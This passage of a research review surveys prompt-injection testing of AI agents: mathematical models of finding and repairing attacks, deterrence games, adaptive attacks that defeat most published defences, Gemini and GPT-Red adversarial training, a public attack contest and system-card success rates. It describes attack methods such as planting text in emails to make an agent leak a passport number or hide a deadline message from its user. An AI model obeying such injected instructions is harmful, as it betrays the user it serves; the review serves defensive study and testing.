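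In their basic model there are N possible attacks. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Developers repair what the testers find before the next round, and every repair lasts. A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over all N attacks gives

P(unfinished after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ,

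which shrinks towards zero. It follows that ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to finish with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left.

Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a million attacks would take just 1,682 rounds. This is probably unrealistic in practice, because if each attack has a 1% chance of discovery per round, the testers must find about 10,000 of them in the first round. Testers who can find only one attack per round cannot give every attack more than about a one-in-a-million chance of discovery.

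Majumdar and Chavan also calculate how many draws it takes to repair every attack when testers draw one at random each time. If there are 1,000 attacks and each repair fixes only the one drawn, finding an unrepaired attack when k remain takes 1,000/k draws on average. Repairing the first half takes about 693 draws on average, but the last attack alone takes 1,000, and the expected total is about 7,485. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the expected total is about 29.

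This is a strong argument for repairs that close off a whole route, as Anthropic did when it stopped its chat assistant from following links inside fetched pages. The process takes longer when the families are not equally likely, because one that turns up once in 10,000 draws will take about 10,000 draws to find, even if a single repair then deals with it. Imperfect repairs are a smaller problem. If a repair works only half the time, the guaranteed rate of progress halves, but the process still finishes as long as failed repairs do not undo earlier ones.

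Discoveries can come from automated tests, human red teams or real incidents. An incident helps prevent later attacks, but only after the first one has harmed someone.

### When the list grows or repairs wear off

Majumdar and Chavan show that when new tools and longer inputs keep making new attacks possible, developers will eventually repair each attack but may never have repaired all of them at once. Suppose that ten new attacks appear each month and that testers have a 10% chance per month of finding each open one. The number of open attacks will settle at around 100, and each will stay open for ten months on average, so the system is stable in one sense but an attacker always has an attack to use.

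Testers' attention can also fade, which lowers their chance of finding an attack in each round. They will still find it eventually if the chances add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t, counting from the second round, they will find the attack, but if it is 1/t², there is a 50% probability that they never will. A team that keeps an old test but runs it less and less often may be in the second case.

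The assumption that repairs last is doubtful for language models, because later training can weaken earlier safety training. Suppose that each round, 0.1% of the repaired attacks start working again, while testers find and repair 1% of the open ones. The share of attacks that work will then settle at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9% (91 of 1,000 attacks), and more rounds of the same testing will not reduce it.

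To guard against this, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such a collection can catch old attacks that return, but each attack needs to be retested more than once because a model may respond differently each time. A tester who wants 95% confidence that an attack now works less than 1% of the time must see it fail 299 times in a row.

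An even bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the full list of attacks. A company can measure how often its tests find attacks it has planted, but not how often they would find attacks nobody has imagined. The figure of 991 rounds therefore applies only to a list that is already defined. Such a list might be realistic for an agent that handles one type of form with two tools, but hardly for one that browses the web.

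### When attacking stops paying

The defender may not need to block every attack if attacking becomes unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The defender leads by choosing m, the rate at which it finds a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates, then chooses its effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the vulnerability.

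The two sides are in a race, which the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). A break-in lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time, so the expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The attacker's first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort earns less. If that initial return is no more than the unit cost of effort, c, the attacker does best not to attack. This happens when mμ is at least θ = vr/c. Below this threshold, the attacker attacks and succeeds with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ).

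For example, if v = 100, r = 0.1 and c = 1, then θ = 10. A defender with m = μ = 2 has mμ = 4, so the probability of a break-in is 1 − √0.4, or about 37%. If better automation halves the attacker's cost, θ doubles to 20 and the probability rises to about 55%, even though the defence hasn't changed. A defender with m = μ = 3.2 would deter the attacker completely at the old cost but face a 28% chance of a break-in at the new one, so an equilibrium like this can fail without anyone discovering a new kind of attack.

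Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. With the original cost and m = μ = 2, suppose that raising either rate by one unit costs the defender 1, and a break-in costs it 10 per unit of time. If the defender changes nothing, its expected loss is about 1.84. The least expensive way to deter the attacker is to raise both rates to about 3.16, which costs 2.32. The defender's best choice is to leave m at 2 and raise μ to about 2.54, for a total cost, including expected losses, of 1.67. The attacker still succeeds about 29% of the time. Full deterrence becomes the defender's best choice only when a break-in costs it at least 20 per unit of time.

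These are the defender's own losses. If customers bear most of the damage, a company may buy much less protection than would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted.

How hard attackers try is a poor guide to how well the defence is working. When the defender gets better at finding vulnerabilities, an attacker who still expects a profit may at first try harder to keep up, even as the chance of success falls. Spending on repair can also help without making break-ins rarer. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples with cheap attacks, a defender who could invest in both discovery and repair faced the same 58% chance of a break-in as one who could invest only in discovery, but its expected time under attack was less than half as long.

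The numbers are illustrative, and the simulations check the algebra, not the behaviour of real attackers. The treatment of time is the least convincing part for prompt injection. An agent can send out a confidential file in seconds, and later repairs cannot recover it. If the attacker gains a single prize V at break-in, μ drops out and deterrence requires m ≥ Vr/c. Fast repair matters again when the attacker wants to reuse the same attack on other people, as attackers of widely used products often do.

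### Other kinds of equilibrium

Researchers who train attacking and defending models together have borrowed other ideas from game theory, mostly to address jailbreaks. In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker moves first by choosing a prompt, and the defender replies. The goal is a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts that a sensible attacker would never send.

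Wen and colleagues proved that if a safe reply such as a refusal is always available, then every reply the defender gives in this equilibrium is safe. An unsafe reply scores below zero and the refusal scores at least zero, so a defender that always picks the highest-scoring reply never picks an unsafe one. But this result depends on the model finding the best reply to every prompt, which is the hardest part to achieve. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, and their training only approximates it.

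The theorem also assumes that the prompt and the reply together determine whether the reply is safe. That makes sense for a request for dangerous instructions, but not for the travel refund email, where the same payment is right or wrong depending on a fact the agent cannot see. Refusing every claim would avoid fraud, but it would also turn away the genuine ones.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a longer conversation. In each round the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before choosing the next prompt, so a reply that looks safe now may make a later attack easier, for instance by suggesting a related topic to ask about. They too consider the full equilibrium impossible to compute, so they use a local one, in which the current prompt fails and small variations on it succeed, on average, at most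 a small fraction ε of the time.

This condition helps distinguish a defence that blocks a single example from one that also works against nearby prompts. But it limits the average success of those prompts, not the success of the best one. If one variation in a hundred works, the condition holds with ε = 0.01, yet an attacker who can keep trying will probably find one that succeeds. The condition also places no limit on attacks that start from a very different prompt.

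## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

A developer cannot learn from theorems how often real attackers will find the prompts that a defence misses. For more than a decade, researchers defending image classifiers repeatedly misjudged how often attackers would get past their defences. An attacker can make such a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven of them obscured the gradient, the information an attacker uses to find the most effective small changes. Attacks that estimated the gradient another way defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested against attacks designed to beat them, up from almost none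 in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all 13 that they examined, and found that teams often tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks generated against it as it learns, has held up better. But as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

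### What a fixed list measures

Many defences against prompt injection are well regarded because of their scores on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, travel and banking tasks while some of the data it reads contains an injection. Its built-in attacks are static, meaning they don't adapt to the defence. The attack that researchers usually report puts every injected instruction into the same template, so hundreds of test cases repeat one attack with different instructions. A filter that has learned to recognise the template can get a perfect score even if it stops few other attacks.

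A defence may also score well because the model already resists the attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

An adaptive attacker sends an injection, sees what happens and revises it. This requires no access to the model's internals. For example, an attacker who plants instructions to pay money into his own account can judge how well they work by counting the payments that arrive.

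### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the lesson from image classifiers to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two members had helped break the image defences. The team chose 12 published defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three more retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, and the last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats this as a sign that the model has followed instructions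 in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from the data rather than the user.

All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing a text, testing it, scoring the result and revising. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to choose the next change, but Nasr and colleagues found these attacks unreliable for text and used them against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, an attacking model is trained further on the results of its attempts. In the search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

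The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks when they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

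For Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues contrast static success rates as low as 1% with adaptive rates above 95%. The contrast is real but depends on the model. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which already had training against injections. Their results for two ordinary commercial models look different:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
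|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The two prompt-based defences made almost no difference to the adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time without a defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether a defence worked. The adaptive test showed that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped GPT-5 Mini, cutting the attack's success rate from 75% to about half. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

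The static attack also gets only one try at each scenario, while the search had up to 800, so part of the search's advantage comes from having more tries. But the search rarely needed all 800. Against Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, it had broken about half the scenarios by the 37th try, whereas an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have broken only about 31%.

Defences that eventually fail can still make the attacker work harder. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. That could matter to an attacker with limited resources, though each try uses few of them. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

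### How much the attackers had to spend

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources, because they wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence, not how much effort it would take. The search attack on the filters, for instance, received each filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. They also chose attacks for each defence separately, so their figures are weak evidence about a system with several different safeguards. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

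They left out agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, the kind that Dongol analysed mathematically. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. The high success rates are therefore evidence only about defences that have to recognise or resist an injection, not about those that remove the agent's ability to act on one.

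Attacks with fewer resources have also worked. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues got past each of the eight defences they tried more than half the time. Ma and colleagues limited their attacking program to six revisions per target, and its only feedback was how often each version succeeded. A single text also had to work across several user requests. Even so, PIGuard's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0% under the standard attack to 28%. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on a different model with far greater resources, so resources probably do matter, but even the limited attack succeeded far more often than the static test had suggested.

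An attacker with little money can still succeed given enough time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user received it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such checks can be reliable when the developer knows exactly which secret to look for, but much of the private material in an inbox is harder to define.

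### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has tested successive versions of Gemini in this way since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. The user's passport number appears earlier in a conversation, and the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry. An attacker has planted text in that email or entry to make Gemini send them the number.

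The attacking program refines a text on invented conversations, often with thousands of queries, and then uses that one fixed text on 500 new conversations. The success rate is therefore the share of victims that a single prepared text would compromise, which is more worrying than the chance of eventually breaking one scenario. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, the best attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and preparing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

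Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on a large collection of generated attacks, paired with the responses it should have given. Shi and colleagues first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

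The most successful of the new attacks prepared against Gemini 2.5 itself reached 94.6% in the calendar scenario. Quoted alone, that figure exaggerates the problem, because it was the worst of six results, from three attack methods in two scenarios. The six averaged about 42%, compared with 89% for the same tests on Gemini 2.0. Training had therefore roughly halved the success rate of adaptive attacks, whereas the static test had suggested a reduction of four-fifths. The training did not noticeably harm the model's ordinary work.

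The improvement was also uneven. An attack that adds random strings almost stopped working, but attacks in natural language remained effective. Shi and colleagues had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, where the most successful attack worked almost as well as before. They also found that more capable models were not reliably safer. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed planted instructions better.

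All these tests used the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products. An attacker outside Google would probably succeed less often.

### Why rewording works

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks against seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, while the most successful of six adaptive attacks had a rate of 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points, compared with about 20 on Qwen3-4B.

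The comparison is not quite fair to the defences, because some of the gap may come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues tried them on only 40 cases, selected from the more vulnerable ones, whereas the static rates cover all 420.

Their explanation is more persuasive than the number. Prompt markers, filters, secret keys and training on examples all depend in some way on whether the incoming text looks or behaves like an injection. But the attacker writes that text, and can keep the malicious instruction while changing whatever the defence detects. The attacker cannot change the user's request, so He and colleagues trained a model to check whether each action follows from it. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against this check more than 10% of the time. The researchers were testing their own defence, though, and the image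 researchers' experience suggests withholding judgement until outsiders have attacked it.

Checking actions against the request also works only if the request is specific enough. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, their attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user had named the action and all its details, such as a new postal address. It succeeded 54% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the data, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An extra item on that list need not look like an order to the agent. This resembles the situation in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, where a legitimate request and an attack can look identical. Users who want to save time will often give such open-ended instructions.

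### A contest with 464 attackers

Other researchers have used a public contest to test the models themselves rather than defences added to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

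An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check urgent emails. A successful attack made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would miss the deadline without knowing why.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did not explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded a little over half as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

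The 0.5% success rate is an average, and results varied widely between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. In fact, 24 had none and 13 had at least one. Uneven effort may explain part of this difference, but the model also seems to have been strong in some situations and weak in others.

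For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could keep scoring with small variations on one idea. Attackers who persisted against these unchanged models kept succeeding, but we can't infer from this that the supply of attacks is endless, or how many different weaknesses a developer would have to fix.

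There is some evidence that the models share many weaknesses. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the strongest model may therefore need little extra effort to break the others. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

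Contestants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may help them resist. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but this claim is too strong. The rates average over beginners as well as experts, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant even with less information.

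### What people find and what programs find

In research on image models, simple programs found attacks far better than people could, but people have often done better than programs against language models. Nasr and colleagues compared the people in their contest with their search program on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

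The advantage came largely from numbers, since hundreds of people with different ideas were competing against one run of one program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A contest is good for finding unusual attacks that a program is unlikely to try, such as the family that worked in 21 scenarios. But this depends on the right person taking part, and a scenario may have gone unbroken because nobody was interested in it.

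Whether a defence succeeds in a contest also depends on how one measures success. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, but the defence failed if success means that nobody got through. A company that receives a few clumsy attacks a year could reasonably find this defence adequate, and one that attracts thousands of skilled attackers could reasonably disagree.

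Programs are better for comparing defences, because every defence can face the same attacker with the same budget. They are also the only practical way to keep up with frequent releases. Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but manual testing soon became too slow and could not have produced the thousands of varied examples they needed for training. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Programs that use a language model to work out why an attempt failed have weakened that claim, and developers have since trained stronger automated attackers.

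But an attack program can raise its score without producing a useful attack. This happened with the attacking model in one test by Nasr and colleagues, so they checked successes by hand. A defence can also make the score useless for improving the attack, much as the early image defences spoiled the gradient. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three attack methods each. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared against the undefended model did better than attacks prepared against the defence itself. They suspect that in these cases the defence had disrupted the search without making the model safe, and recommend using both kinds of attack.

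An automated attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new training method against injections and tests it with an adaptive attack. The attack made no progress, because in most set-ups no attempt ever succeeded and the attacking program had no partial success to build on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, and claims protection only against static attacks.

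## Experiments in which attackers and defenders improve together

In most adaptive tests, the attacker learns while the defence stays fixed. In practice, developers retrain their models on the attacks they find, and attackers then start again on the new version. Over many rounds, attacks might die out, settle at a steady rate or keep returning in new forms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published evidence on this since mid-2026, using AI models as both attackers and defenders.

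### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and gave it about as much further reinforcement learning as a production model gets. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of files. The training software picks one piece of outside content that the defending model will read, perhaps a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker may edit only that content. It can practise on the defender and see how each attempt went before it submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. An attack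 that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something no outsider could reach, earns nothing. Both models then learn from the result.

In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues studied how attacker and defender affect each other. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist the current kind of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and elaborate ones only later.

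The results suggest that the attacker and defender both kept improving. Two models that train against each other can instead cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each forgetting how to beat an old strategy while it learns to beat a new one. In this run, attackers from late in training did better than early ones against nearly every version of the defender, and the defender got steadily better at resisting attacks from separate tests. It also ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. However, a single run of limited length can't show whether the attacker would eventually have stopped finding new attacks that worked.

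### Variety and volume

In preliminary experiments OpenAI used only one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders with different strengths helped, because the attacker then had to look for each one's particular weakness. Attacks that had beaten one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied how a defender is affected when the attacker gets stuck like this. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks, then retrained small models on the successful attacks from each. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then tested the retrained models against three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 new tasks. The most effective method hijacked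 the model trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of the tasks, despite its larger training set, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

That comparison used reinforcement learning. He and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour, and repeated everything on Llama-8B. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the numbers are small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the widest gap is 19 hijacked tasks with the larger collection against 11 with the smaller. The other two gaps are 11 against 10 and 8 against 6, and in the fourth set-up the larger collection did better by one task. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't always help, but weak evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

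According to He and colleagues, this happens because an attack program keeps reusing whatever works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these can reward new wording even when the strategy is the same. To check this, the researchers had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and rate, from 0 to 1, how well each program's strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first few intervals. Their own program, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy, and it reached about 0.6.

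They then trained defenders on PIPETTE's attacks and taught them to check each action against the user's request. Attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Because the defenders also learned this check, it is unclear how much the variety of attacks contributed. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62% before training, so it did not become safer by refusing to work. Under the copying method, however, Llama-8B's completion rate fell from 40% to about 16%, which makes its low rate of hijacking less impressive.

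Developers can also pick the wrong training method if they compare methods only on fixed attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to respond to a prompt containing an injection as if the injection were absent. One trains the model to reproduce the answer it would have given to the clean prompt, and the other trains it to reproduce the internal activations the clean prompt would have produced. On one benchmark of fixed attacks against gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the answer-trained version and 29.6% against the activation-trained one. When Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against each version, using a different benchmark, the order reversed, with attacks succeeding 57.4% of the time against the answer-trained version and 37.0%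 against the activation-trained one.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI has trained its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training carried over to new attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some collections of tasks out of the training, including all those involving coding agents. Despite exceptionally expensive training, GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% of the held-out attacks in the hardest set, and 89% in the easiest. The researchers had chosen many of these attacks for their strength, so the model would probably resist a larger share of everyday ones.

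It did much better in an exercise based on the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the contest's scenarios, after a chance to practise on each one. Its success rate fell with every generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the contestants' attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. GPT-Red was a harder test than the contestants, since it had beaten GPT-5.1 far more often in the same scenarios. OpenAI tested the models without its product safeguards, so an equally skilled outsider attacking the products would probably succeed less often.

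The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying might break a larger share of the scenarios. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the defender in this test was one generation ahead of the attacker. The obvious next step is to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and see how far the success rate rises again. OpenAI says it will keep training stronger attackers and defenders.

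### When the attacker is as good as the defender

Google DeepMind varied both the attacker and the defender in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios built for the experiment, in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and encounters an injection meant to make it do something unrelated. In one, the agent is booking a tutoring session for the user, and the injection is an instruction to record some blood-pressure readings.

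The goals were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has not noticed that the request came from the wrong source. When the goal is harmless, the model has to judge the request by its source. The researchers add that harmless steps can be harmful in combination. For example, encrypting files and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack.

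The attacker was sixteen agents, all running on the same model and working in eight pairs. They shared notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts, and had up to 320 tries between them at each scenario. The researchers switched off the safety filters around the Gemini models on both sides. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender resisted all of the first 150 tries.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
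|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Argon resisted every attack by the three Flash models. In separate runs, attackers built on the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded against it in about 3% of scenarios. Against an equally capable attacker, Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66%.

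The figures for models attacking themselves are the most useful for judging whether the contest converges. They are 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%, in order of release. Defence made a large gain between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, but has since roughly kept pace with attack. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 82% and 87% could easily be chance. Flash is also Google's cheaper line of models, so the step to Argon probably reflects the change of line as well as the passage of time.

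The attacks broke 13 of Argon's scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170, so a larger budget would probably have let them break more. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Argon's attacking agents consult the leaderboard more often once they have tried the strategies they were given, and they converge on promising strategies faster than weaker models do.

The attackers did far better still when they could learn from one scenario to the next. In most of the experiments, they started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In one comparison, Argon attacked 3.8 Flash starting with an empty list instead. 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when the attackers could add each new strategy that worked. Kurakin and colleagues report this comparison only for 3.8 Flash, but it suggests that Argon's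 87% may also be too favourable, since real attackers keep track of what works.

However, real attackers have to get past Google's external safeguards. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, attackers running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%) on 3.6 Flash, with 25 tries at each. The same model had broken 89% of the main scenarios on the same target, with 150 tries and no safeguards. The two tests also differed in their tasks and goals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the safeguards.

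### Rates from other published tests

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The percentages often measure different things, so they can't always be compared directly. The table below lists some of these results beside the GPT-Red and Argon results.

| Model | Attack | Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | Within 1, 10 and 100 tries | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
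| Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive, on a coding agent | Within 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive, on an agent using a graphical interface | Within 1 and 200 tries | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude browser agent | Adaptive, in 129 browser environments | Per attempt | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, in the contest's scenarios | Average over attempts | Under 4% |
| Recent Gemini models | Replayed attacks from the contest | Share that work | Under 1% |
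| Gemini 4 Argon | Sixteen Argon agents, harmless goals | Scenarios broken within 150 and 320 tries | 13%, 34% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The 63% is well below the 99% expected if each try were independent, so the model seems to have been much stronger in some situations than in others, as in the public contest. Rival models at the time did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

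Opus 4.6 varied even more. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a vendor's article about Anthropic's system card, contrasts the model's perfect record as a coding agent with its 78.6% failure rate in a graphical interface, and concludes that prompt injection depends on the setting rather than the model. The setting matters a great deal, but so does the model. In DeepMind's 100 scenarios, 1% remained unbroken for GLM-5.3 and 66% for Argon after 320 tries by the strongest attacker.

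The 31.5% figure for Claude in a browser comes from VentureBeat and, according to the headline, applies before Anthropic's safeguards engage. VentureBeat warns against comparing it with another published score, 0.963 for resistance to known attacks on one kind of product, because only the 31.5% figure involved an adaptive attacker.

For some older models, developers published little that can be compared. An earlier VentureBeat article found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not show how success rates changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's system card for Gemini 3 claimed an improvement without giving absolute rates. Anthropic published more, so its models can look worse just because their failures are visible.

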